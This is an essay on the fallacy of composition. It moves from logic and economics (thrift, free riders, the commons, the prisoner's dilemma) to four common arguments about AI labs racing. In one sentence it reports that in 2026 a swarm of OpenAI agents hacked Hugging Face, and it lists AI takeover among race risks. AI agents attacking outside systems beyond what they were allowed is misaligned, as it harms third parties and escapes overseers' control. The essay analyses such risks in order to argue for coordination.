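# The fallacy of composition in arguments about AI races and collective action

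## What the fallacy of composition is, and when reasoning from parts to whole is sound

The fallacy of composition is the error of concluding, without further support, that a whole has a property because its parts have it, as in "each AI lab is acting sensibly, so the AI industry is acting sensibly." Logicians class it as an informal fallacy, an error they find easier to explain by an argument's content than by its logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with an investigative team whose members are all excellent researchers. It doesn't follow that the team is excellent, because its members may be unable to work together. Economists use the term often, and Paul Samuelson included it in the first chapter of his textbook.

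Reasoning from parts to whole is often sound. If every part of a desk is metal, the desk is metal. In *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms* (2013), the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro therefore uses the neutral term "argument from composition" for any inference from parts to whole, and keeps "fallacy of composition" for the ones that fail. Without the neutral term, writers end up claiming that the fallacy is sometimes not fallacious.

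### The form of the argument

Gough and Daniel (2009), in *The Fallacy of Composition*, write out the argument with the premise that speakers normally leave unspoken:

1. All the parts of X have property P.
2. What holds of a thing's parts also holds of the thing. (unstated)
3. Therefore, X has property P.

The conclusion follows if line 2 is granted, so the argument is only as good as line 2. Line 2 is false as a general claim, because a reader can understand every word of an article and still not understand the article. But the argument about the metal desk has the same three-line form, and it is sound. Gough and Daniel take this to show that nobody can identify the fallacy from the form of the argument alone, a conclusion the philosopher William Rowe reached in 1962.

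Ritola (2009), in *Commentary on Gough & Daniel*, objects that line 2 commits the speaker to far too broad a claim. Someone who argues that a desk is metal because its parts are metal has made no claim about properties in general. A fairer version of the unstated premise is that if all the parts of this desk are metal, the desk is metal. This version covers only the property at issue and gives the critic a definite claim to examine. Ritola adds that many arguments from composition are not meant to establish their conclusions with certainty. A hockey fan who reads the list of players before the season and expects a team of good players to do well is using the parts as weak evidence about the whole, and knows that this evidence can mislead.

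Writers also use the name for different things. In *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014), Finocchiaro separates three notions that tend to run together:

- **From a distributive to a collective term.** A term applies distributively when it applies to each member of a class singly, and collectively when it applies to all of them together. The example comes from Irving Copi's logic textbook: a bus uses more gasoline than a car, therefore all buses use more gasoline than all cars. The premise compares one vehicle with one vehicle. The conclusion depends also on how many buses and cars there are, and the premise has no information about that.
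- **From the parts of a thing to the thing.** Copi again has the stock example: every part of a certain machine is light, so the machine is light.
- **From the members of a group to the group.** What benefits one farmer who grazes cattle on a shared pasture would, on this reasoning, benefit all the farmers if all of them did it.

Finocchiaro thinks that mixing the bus example with the other two only causes confusion. The inference about buses can fail because of numbers alone, even if the buses don't interact. In the farmers example, the problem is that each farmer's cattle leave less grass for everyone else's.

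Some of the confusion dates back to Aristotle, whose *Sophistical Refutations* treats composition as a trick of wording. "It is possible to write while not writing" is true if it means that a person who is not writing is still able to write, and absurd if it means that a person can do both at once. His *Rhetoric* is closer to the modern idea. ICAR's *Composition and Division*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, recounts the case of Orestes, who killed his mother because she had killed his father. It is right that a woman who kills her husband should die, and right that a son should avenge his father, but the two together may not make it right for a son to kill his mother. In 1826, Richard Whately wrote in *Elements of Logic* that there was "no Fallacy more common, or more likely to deceive". One of his examples is a spendthrift who can afford each expense separately but forgets that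 all of them together will ruin him.

### Which properties carry over

The best-known attempt to distinguish sound reasoning from parts to whole from the fallacy is *The fallacies of composition and division* (van Eemeren and Grootendorst, 1999). It proposes a test with two questions about the property being attributed to the whole.

Whether reasoning from parts to whole is sound depends partly on whether the property is absolute or relative. An absolute property, such as being white or being cotton, belongs to a thing without any comparison. A relative property depends on a standard, which usually varies with the kind of thing. For example, a light aeroplane is light for an aeroplane but too heavy for a person to carry.

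The other question is whether the property depends on structure, meaning how the parts fit together. A heap of green peas is green however the peas are arranged, but edible ingredients make an edible meal only if someone combines them in the right way.

The answers can combine in four ways, and according to van Eemeren and Grootendorst, the property can pass from parts to whole in only one of them.

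| | Structure-independent | Structure-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | red, white, glass, iron, wooden: **transfers** | round, rectangular, edible, poisonous: does not transfer |
| **Relative** | heavy, light, big, small, slim: does not transfer | good, expensive, strong, poor: does not transfer |

If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden, because being wooden involves no comparison and doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. But a chair whose parts are all cheap may still be expensive. We judge a plank's price against other planks and a chair's price against other chairs, and the price of a chair also reflects its design. A chair by the designer Gerrit Rietveld, for example, is made of fairly cheap material but costs a great deal.

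The inference from world-class players to a world-class football team fails on both questions. A world-class team has to meet different requirements from a world-class player, and its players have to suit one another. With sodium and chlorine, the inference fails only on structure. Each is poisonous, and being poisonous is an absolute property, but it depends on how the elements are combined. When they combine chemically, they make table salt.

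The test gives the correct result for an example that its designers did not choose, Finocchiaro's "every part of this machine has mass, so the machine has mass." Having mass involves no standard and does not depend on arrangement, so it belongs in the top left cell, and the inference is valid. Finocchiaro uses the example to show that an argument can be valid even if its only stated premise is about the parts.

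In a slightly different example, from Matthew Van Cleave's logic textbook, someone concludes that a gymnastics team weighs less than 110 pounds because each member does. The inference is wrong because the members' weights add up, even though the property looks absolute and structure-independent. The team's arrangement doesn't affect its weight, and 110 pounds is the same for a gymnast and a team, whereas the standard for "light" depends on which of them is being described.

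Sorting properties by these two questions cannot be enough to show whether they transfer from parts to whole. "Less than 110 pounds" and "more than 110 pounds" must fall in the same cell, because if one is relative for being a comparison, so is the other. Yet only "more than 110 pounds" passes from each gymnast to the team. One also has to know how the quantity combines, whether by adding, averaging or in some other way.

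Finocchiaro concludes that the test gives at best necessary conditions for transfer, not sufficient ones. The conditions may not even be necessary. Ritola points out that "soft" is a relative term, yet a mattress with only soft parts can reasonably be expected to be soft. The table works better as a list of things to check than as a decision procedure. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst themselves warn that words like "poisonous" and "light" don't show which kind of property they name, so each case has to be examined separately.

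The fallacy of division is the reverse error, concluding that the parts have a property because the whole has it. In Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's example, someone concludes that a government's ministers must be irresolute because the cabinet is. But every minister may be very resolute and want something different, which is why the cabinet cannot decide. Some properties can be safely inferred in one direction but not the other. If a whole team of gymnasts weighs less than 1,000 pounds, so does each gymnast, but the team may weigh more than 1,000 pounds even if each gymnast weighs less.

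### Whether it is one fallacy at all

In *Duets, Cartoons, and Tragedies*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (2009) argues that the fallacy of composition is real and important. She came to the subject from work on political reconciliation, where speakers constantly move from what individuals feel to what nations feel. If John is a terrific tenor and Susan a brilliant soprano, it does not follow that their duet will be superb, because they have to harmonise. An inference from individuals to a group can fail because it leaves out the relationships that make them a group, or because individuals are conscious and groups are not.

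Govier uses South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission to distinguish the fallacy of composition from hasty generalisation, the error of relying on too few cases. The Commission's defenders told stories of individual victims forgiving individual wrongdoers, then spoke of reconciliation between black and white South Africans as groups. More stories would have made a bigger sample, but they would still have been about individuals. Govier argues that something has to happen at the level of the groups for one group to reconcile with another.

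Govier describes how facts about some members can sometimes support a conclusion about the whole group. Suppose the executive of a political organisation debates whether to use the post, decides that letters go missing too often, and chooses another method. The members hear of it and do not object. One can then fairly conclude that the organisation distrusts the postal service, because the executive followed a procedure, had authority to act for the members, and had their tacit agreement. It is harder to draw such conclusions about a crowd. If 200,000 people march in Paris and about a hundred smash windows, one cannot fairly call the protest destructive without knowing whether the rest cheered, tried to stop them, or went home.

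Finocchiaro admires much of this but rejects the conclusion. On the traditional understanding, a fallacy is a common kind of argument that seems correct but is not. Govier observes that arguments from composition can be deductions, analogies, generalisations from a sample or inferences to the best explanation. Finocchiaro replies that arguments with so little in common do not form a kind, and so do not fit the traditional definition. He also finds no distinctive error in them. He thinks they go wrong through oversimplification, when the arguer leaves out complications at the small scale or in the way small effects combine into large ones. He developed this idea from an anonymous comment on an economist's online essay.

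Much of the disagreement between Govier and Finocchiaro is about classification. Both accept that some arguments from composition succeed, and both trace the failures to something the arguer left out. Finocchiaro is right that the name alone does not separate good arguments from bad ones. But "oversimplification" covers many mistakes, and Govier's account at least identifies which simplification to look for.

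Govier can also be too strict. She says that someone who infers that a cookie is brown because all its visible parts are brown is right only by luck, since this general pattern of reasoning is unreliable. Ritola replies that a person who understands how colour works has a good reason to make the inference, which seems right. The same defence applies to inferring that a machine has mass because its parts do.

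### Using the label in a debate

The two positions differ on who has the burden of proof. A follower of Govier can object whenever a speaker moves from individuals to a group without a linking step, and the speaker then has to supply one, such as a procedure, a representative, or some sign of consent. On Finocchiaro's view, a critic who calls an argument a fallacy of composition has to show that the speaker really reasoned from parts to whole, and then explain why the property does not carry over in this case.

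His example of a critic who explains why such an inference fails is the political scientist Robert Dahl. The sociologist Robert Michels had argued in 1911 that political parties inevitably fall under the control of a few leaders, and that democratic societies must therefore do so as well. Dahl objected that even if every party is controlled by a few leaders, it does not follow that a few people control the political system, because the parties compete with one another for power. His objection did not depend on the phrase "fallacy of composition", which he never used.

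Even a well-made charge of the fallacy of composition rests on factual assumptions. Dufour (2013), in a commentary on Finocchiaro, notes that Dahl's objection to Michels holds only where parties compete. In a country where the parties, the press and the state administration are closely entangled, control by a few could spread from the parties to the whole system, and Michels's inference would look much stronger. Dufour also browsed the French National Library's catalogue for works on fallacies and found almost no theory after the seventeenth century but many accusations, all against an opponent.

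Arguments are sometimes wrongly accused of committing the fallacy. The philosopher Stephen Haller charged that arguments about global warming commit it when they combine climate data from different regions into a single average, and Gough and Daniel repeat the charge. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Do Arguments for Global Warming Commit a Fallacy of Composition?*, disagrees. He accepts that a parallel argument about global pollution is fallacious, but holds that the critics have confused the argument that the planet is warming with the argument that all the effects of warming are harmful. He says the second argument fails as a hasty generalisation.

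## How economists use the idea: saving, shared pastures and group effort

Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the most popular economics textbook of the twentieth century, made the fallacy of composition a standard warning to students. The 1955 edition, which Finocchiaro quotes, takes its definition from books on logic. A person commits the fallacy by claiming that something true of a part is also true of the whole "on that account alone". Finocchiaro emphasizes the last four words. Because of them, the definition doesn't cover someone who also has a premise about how the parts affect one another.

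Samuelson introduces the idea with seven statements that sound paradoxical but are true. One is that if all farmers work hard and good weather produces a bumper crop, total farm income may fall. Suppose each farmer normally sells 100 bushels of wheat at $5 and earns $500. If only one farmer grows 20% more, that farmer sells 120 bushels at the same price and earns $600. If every farmer grows 20% more, the price might have to drop to $3.50 for all the wheat to sell, since people don't eat much more bread when it is cheaper. Each farmer then earns $420.

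The 1989 edition, which Samuelson wrote with William Nordhaus, opens instead with people at a football game who jump up to see better. Once everybody is standing, the view is no better than before. *Economic Reasoning and Fallacy of Composition* (Finocchiaro, 2016) includes a similar list from the economist Leonard Silk. One employer who cuts wages may hire more workers, but if all employers cut wages, workers have less to spend and there may be fewer jobs.

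In all these cases, the claim about the individual is true as long as everyone else carries on as before, but that condition fails when everyone does the same thing. Finocchiaro adds that the claim about the individual sometimes only seems true. The error is then already in the premise, before any reasoning from part to whole.

### The paradox of thrift

Samuelson's best-known example is saving. During a depression, people's attempts to save more may reduce the community's total saving, because one person's spending is another person's income. In the lecture slides *The Paradox of Thrift*, Geerolf (2020) traces the idea back to Bernard Mandeville, who wrote in 1714 that it was an error to expect the frugality that enriches a family to enrich a nation.

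A small model shows how it works. Let Y be national income. Households spend 100 plus 80% of their income, and firms invest 50 plus 5% of national income, since they are more likely to expand when sales are high. Income settles at the level where it equals total spending:

Y = (100 + 0.8Y) + (50 + 0.05Y), so 0.15Y = 150 and Y = 1,000.

Households spend 900 and save 100, which equals what firms invest. Suppose households try to save 20 more at every level of income, so that they spend 80 + 0.8Y. Sales fall by 20, and so does income. The people who lose that income cut their spending by 16, and firms cut investment by 1. Income then falls by another 17, and so on in shrinking rounds, until it has dropped from 1,000 to 130 ÷ 0.15, or about 867. Saving is then 0.2 × 867 − 80, or about 93, which is 7 less than before households tried to save more.

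The same model also explains why thrift works for one household. Suppose the model's figures are in millions of dollars and are divided equally among 10,000 households, so that each earns $100,000 and saves $10,000. If one household saves $2,000 more, national income falls by about $13,300, or about $1.33 per household. The thrifty household keeps almost all of its extra saving, while the others together save about $2,670 less. If all 10,000 households try to save $2,000 more, each loses about $13,300 of income and its saving falls to about $9,330.

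Critics object that the model leaves out interest rates. When households save more, lenders have more to lend and accept a lower rate, and cheaper borrowing leads firms to invest more. How much this helps depends on how strongly firms respond:

| | Before | Households try to save 20 more | Same, and firms invest 5 more at every income | Same, and firms invest 20 more at every income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
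| Income | 1,000 | 867 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Consumption | 900 | 773 | 800 | 880 |
| Saving and investment | 100 | 93 | 100 | 120 |

If firms add 20, the attempt to save succeeds completely and nobody's income falls. If they add between 5 and 20, households save more in total, but their incomes fall. Total saving falls, as the strict form of the paradox requires, only if firms add less than 5.

Keynesians, followers of the economist John Maynard Keynes, reply that we should expect a weak response in a slump. Firms that can't sell what they already make have little reason to expand, even if loans are cheap, and interest rates already near zero can't fall much further. Samuelson accepted that this reply fails at full employment. Workers and materials no longer used for consumer goods are then available for investment, and the old advice to save is right for the country as well as the household.

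Geerolf offers some evidence for the Keynesian side. Tax increases meant to reduce government deficits raise public saving, so investment should rise if the interest-rate argument is right. Alesina, Favero and Giavazzi found in 2019 that investment fell after such increases. This evidence is only suggestive, because higher taxes can also discourage investment directly. The International Monetary Fund concluded in 2015 that most of the slump in business investment after the financial crisis reflected weak economic activity, which fits the model's assumption that firms invest less when income is low.

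Thies (1996), in *The Paradox of Thrift*, takes a much more hostile view and celebrates the paradox's disappearance from the 1992 edition of Samuelson's textbook. He argues that Keynesian economics depends on wages and prices not falling when demand falls. If they fell freely, employment could recover without more spending. The Keynesian James Tobin denied that the theory needs this assumption, while Samuelson thought most of Keynes's insights would have survived if Keynes had assumed that wages resist falling. Thies also says the paradox is not in Keynes's *General Theory*. He is right that Keynes did not blame unemployment on sudden bursts of thrift, but in a passage Geerolf reproduces, Keynes wrote that every attempt to save more by consuming less will affect incomes so much that it "necessarily defeats itself".

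A finance minister commits the fallacy of composition by arguing that everyone should save during a slump because saving makes a household richer. A household that saves because it fears unemployment is making no claim about the nation, so it does not commit the fallacy.

### Why groups with a common interest may not act on it

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) asked when people will work for something that would benefit them all. He studied collective goods, which are benefits that nobody can feasibly withhold from any member of the group. A tariff, for example, lets every producer in an industry charge more, including those who gave nothing to the lobbying campaign.

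Suppose a contribution costs the contributor 20 and produces benefits worth 100, which the group shares equally. In a group of four, each contributor gets back 25 and gains 5, so a self-interested member contributes. In a group of ten, a contributor gets back only 10 and loses 10, so no self-interested member contributes. Yet if all ten contributed, each would get back 100 and gain 80. A member who held back while the other nine contributed would gain 90.

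Olson's general condition is that a member will contribute alone only if their fraction of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by that gain, which here is 20 ÷ 100, or one fifth. A large group can therefore still get a contribution if its members' shares are unequal. If one of the ten members receives 30% of the benefits, that member gets back 30 and contributes alone, and the other nine benefit without contributing. Olson calls this a tendency for the small to exploit the great. He also expects small groups to stop contributing too early. If a second contribution from the same member of the group of four would produce only 60, that member would get back 15 and so does not contribute again, although the group would gain three times the cost.

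David Hume had seen in the eighteenth century that the size of a group affects whether its members cooperate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the philosopher Garrett Cullity quotes Hume's example of two neighbours who can easily agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each knows that the project will fail if he does not do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not manage it, since each would try to leave the work to the others.

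Foreseeing the problem does not solve it. Olson compares the member of a large group to a firm in a competitive industry, where all the firms would like a higher price but each wants to sell more. A firm that foresees a fall in price and cuts its own output loses more than if it had not, because the price falls anyway and it has less to sell. Olson concludes that large groups need either compulsion or a separate reward that only contributors receive. Trade unions, for instance, can offer their members discounted insurance. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) calls such rewards "selective incentives". Even states, which can appeal to patriotism, have to collect taxes, and Olson found no major state in modern history that had funded itself through voluntary contributions.

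Olson's claim about size is more doubtful than the rest. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) cite empirical research in which larger groups are more likely to act. They find this unsurprising, since larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. The arithmetic above also puts larger groups at a disadvantage by assumption, because it divides a fixed 100 among the members. If a contribution instead gives every member a benefit of 25, as cleaner air might, it is worth making whether the group has four members or four thousand. Size matters most when each member's share shrinks as the group grows.

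The reasoning that Olson attacks is often described as a fallacy of composition. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, all the theories he overturned rest on one. But that entry uses the name for mistaken inferences both from part to whole and from whole to part. Inferring that each member will act because the group would gain if its members acted is a fallacy of division, since it goes from the whole to a part. Olson also mentions a related argument from composition, that groups must pursue their interests because individuals pursue theirs. Both arguments fail because each person's interest includes letting others contribute instead.

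### Shared pastures

Economists call Olson's situation a collective action problem, meaning that all members of a group would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason not to. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the most famous example in 1968, which he called "the tragedy of the commons". Each herder on a shared pasture has reason to add animals, but when all the herders do so, they ruin the pasture.

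Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but does 150 of damage to the grazing, spread equally over all ten. The owner bears 15 of the damage and so gains 85, while the group as a whole loses 50. If each herder adds a cow, each earns 100, bears 150 of damage, and ends up 50 worse off. A herder who refrains while the other nine add cows does even worse, losing 135.

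The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that this outcome can be avoided. She studied communities that had managed shared resources without state regulation or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and anyone who broke it had to pay a fine. In the example above, any fine over 85 makes the extra cow unprofitable if the owner is sure to be caught.

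Ostrom found that whether a group succeeds depends on conditions that include reliable information. Enforcement also uses up resources, so, as Cullity notes, a group that relies on monitoring and punishment gets its benefit less efficiently than one whose members cooperate willingly. Still, Ostrom's cases refute the inference from "each herder has reason to overgraze" to "the herders will overgraze", because herders can also talk, make rules and watch one another.

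### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to separate situations that look alike. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked out the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In this table, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's:

| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Other cooperates | Other defects |
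|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you 1 more whatever the other player does. The other player is in the same position, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

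An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. Mutual cooperation is better for both actors, but it is not an equilibrium, because either actor can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

The assurance game changes only the rewards when the other player cooperates:

| **Assurance game** | Other cooperates | Other defects |
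|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is best if the other player defects, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If you expect the other player to cooperate with probability p, cooperating brings you 4p on average and defecting brings you 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above one half. Two players who would both like to cooperate can still end up with 1 each if neither trusts the other enough.

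The remedies differ too. In the assurance game, a believable promise or good information about the other player may be enough for both to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who believes the promise still gains by defecting, so something has to change the payoffs, as the fine does in Törbel.

Real groups do not always fit the prisoner's dilemma, even when some members leave the work to others. In Cullity's example, a resident may gain by not paying for a police service that millions of others fund, but the same resident may gain by joining a local vigilante group if there is no police service. The best choice depends on how many others contribute, which is never the case in a prisoner's dilemma.

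### Counterfinality and suboptimality

Neither game requires anyone to reason badly. In *Logic and Society* (1978), the social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes two kinds of bad collective outcome, only one of which comes from a mistake. He calls that kind counterfinality, a term he took from Jean-Paul Sartre. Everyone acts on a belief that is true for any one of them alone but false if all act on it, and the result is one they did not intend. Elster connects counterfinality with one form of the fallacy of composition, the inference that what is possible for any one person must be possible for everyone at once. The other kind is suboptimality, in which each person foresees what the others will do, but they still reach an outcome that all would prefer to avoid.

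Samuelson's wheat farmers can illustrate both. Suppose every farmer plants enough to grow 20 extra bushels, and the price drops from $5 to $3.50. If the extra wheat costs $4 a bushel to grow, each farmer loses $10 on it. They planted it because they expected to sell at $5, as any one of them could have if the others had not planted more. This is counterfinality, and they would not have planted the extra wheat if they had forecast the price accurately.

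If the extra wheat costs only $3 a bushel, each farmer makes $10 on it even at the lower price. A farmer who foresees the drop therefore plants anyway, because a farmer who held back alone would lose the $10 and still sell the rest of the crop at $3.50. After paying for the extra wheat, each farmer has $360, compared with $500 if they had all held back. This is suboptimality. The farmers need an agreement that limits what all of them plant, because a better forecast would not change their decisions.

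The planting and the fall in price are the same in both cases. Elster accepted that counterfinality and suboptimality often look identical from the outside, so we can only tell them apart if we know what people believed. Only the farmers who all counted on $5 committed a fallacy. But an observer can commit one about either group by concluding that extra planting must be good for farmers as a whole because it pays each farmer who does it.

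## Which arguments about the AI race commit the fallacy

AI labs can be in the same position as Samuelson's wheat farmers. Racing means developing AI at full speed, and pacing means developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up. Four common arguments about racing start from something that may be true of each lab and draw a conclusion about the labs as a group.

### "Each lab's choice to race is rational, so the race is rational"

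With its unstated premise written out, the argument runs:

1. Racing is the rational choice for each lab, given what the others may do.
2. What is rational for each lab is rational for the labs as a group. (unstated)
3. Therefore, it is rational for the labs as a group to race.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, and they form a prisoner's dilemma. Two actors get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. An actor that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each actor therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so line 1 is true. But both do better if both hold back than if both race, so line 3 is false.

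"Rational" fails both parts of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's test. It is a relative property, because a choice is rational only by comparison with the chooser's other options, and no single lab has the option of making every lab pace. It also depends on structure, because what a lab gains by racing depends on what its rivals do.

Nobody chose the race, either. Unlike the organisation in Govier's postal example, the labs have no executive authorised to decide for them all. "The race is rational" can therefore only mean that the race serves the labs' common interest, which is false given the payoffs.

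### "Each lab's risk is acceptable, so the total risk is acceptable"

Suppose ten labs each run a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each considers 5% acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that no lab causes one is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 40%.

Even if each AI lab is safe on its own, the labs together may not be, for much the same reason that a gymnastics team can weigh more than 110 pounds when each gymnast weighs less. Small risks add up, and the total can exceed a limit even when each risk is below it. Someone might still accept a combined risk of 40% if ten labs brought ten times the benefit of one, but labs with similar models would find many of the same cures, so the total benefit would be smaller than that.

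The total depends heavily on how the risks are related:

| If each of ten labs has a 5% risk and... | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| all ten fail together or not at all | 5% |
| half of each lab's risk comes from one shared cause | about 25% |
| the risks are independent | about 40% |
| no more than one lab can ever fail | 50% |

The labs' risks are probably correlated. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every leading lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

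Correlation between the labs' failures lowers the total risk only if each lab's risk really is 5%. Correlation also makes a failure at one lab evidence about the risk at the others. If the labs learn from a rival's accident that their own risk is 30%, the total risk is at least 30%, even if they can only fail together.

A lab's risk estimate may also depend on how fast its rivals move. A lab that expects to spend a year on testing will run a larger risk than it planned if competition forces it to release after six months.

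The same arithmetic applies to different kinds of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from building it, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%. These risks may not be independent, though. Evidence that AI will not take over could raise the estimated risk of misuse, since it would suggest that people can control a very powerful tool.

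### "If we stop, someone else will build it, so stopping is futile"

Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats a report of Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. That may be true of every lab. If only one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stops, the other two carry on. But it doesn't follow that someone will build the technology if all three stop, because the labs that would have carried on have stopped too.

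The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the argument to countries in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This involves no fallacy as a claim about the United States alone, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that a joint pause by both countries would achieve nothing.

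Bessent's premise is also open to question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race regardless of what its rivals do, and that a country that races gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Two governments could each be right that the other will not pause, because each is racing in response to the other.

This criticism does not apply to a more general form of the argument. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. This is not an inference from parts to whole, because "somebody" includes people who have not started yet. If the belief is true, an indefinite pause will fail, but a delay could still be valuable. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of work on alignment, which means making AI systems act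 as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

### "We will gain a lead and spend it on safety"

Suppose three labs each expect to build a dangerously capable system in 24 months. If only one of them races, it could finish in 18 months and spend the next six making the system safe before the others catch up. If all three race, they all finish in 18 months, so none has a lead and each has lost six months it could have spent on safety.

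The race is a case of counterfinality if each lab expected the others to keep their old speed, because speeding up would have worked for any one lab alone. It is a case of suboptimality if the labs foresaw that their rivals would speed up too and raced only to avoid falling behind.

Even for a single lab, a lead may be too short to be much use. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) puts Chinese models that anyone can download only four months behind the best American ones.

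Some labs add that they must be first because they alone would use the technology responsibly, which can be true of at most one lab. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio attributes this belief to every American lab and rejects it.

Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is different because part of it does not require a lead: all labs can adopt a safety practice at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Those companies then usually become more interested in those practices. But Amodei also says that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If several labs try to lead to make the strategy work better, they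 will speed up the field further.

### Whether the labs reason this way

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, explain how a company can improve its expected place in a race by spending less on safety and more on speed. This worsens its rivals' expected places, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once every company has done so, they are all roughly where they started in the race, but their systems are more dangerous.

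Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. It arises only if being first brings a real advantage, which they don't take for granted because latecomers can learn from the leader's research. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't cut safety in the same way because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

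In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter which says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for coordination, not yet a call to slow down.

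Amodei made that call in September. He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

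Martin says the labs see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds more like an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down.

In either game, lab leaders who see the trap and race anyway do not commit the fallacy. A government minister who visits every lab and finds sensible people with good reasons for their decisions might commit it by concluding that the industry as a whole is safe.

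Critics of the labs can commit the fallacy of division by arguing that since all the labs should slow down, each should slow down alone. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first set of payoffs, an actor that holds back alone gets 0 while the other keeps racing. So a lab that calls for a general slowdown while it continues to race isn't necessarily hypocritical. But this doesn't excuse everything a lab does, because it can take some precautions alone. Axios reports, for example, that OpenAI paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face incident.

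### The same reasoning among employees

In October 2026, Bengio asked lab employees who put safety first to leave. He acknowledges that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and think the best they can do is make their own work as safe as possible.

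This reasoning can be sound for one engineer, whom the lab might replace with somebody less careful. It does not follow that the race would continue unchanged if hundreds of engineers left together. Amodei's experience with recruits suggests that labs respond even when only a few people turn them down and say why.

Bengio would commit the fallacy of division if his only argument were that each employee should leave because the race would slow if everyone left. He also gives a reason that applies to a single employee. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that respects human safety instructions, needs staff, and a researcher who joins can do useful work there even if nobody else leaves a lab. Benton (2026) describes a similar move, to the independent evaluator METR, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

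But the appeal has its own problem of composition. Each departure might do some good, but if all the careful employees leave and the labs keep going, the labs could become more dangerous.

### Whether racing is rational for each lab

The first argument may fail before it gets from each lab to the group. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that racing serves anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They revise the payoffs in two steps:

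| Your payoff if... | Both hold back | You race alone | Both race | You hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing are right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may also be unable to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision accounts for the catastrophic risks of a race, but the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second accounts for doubts about whether the first country with AGI could dominate the others, which might steal the model or sabotage the project. A country that races alone then gains no more than it would from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

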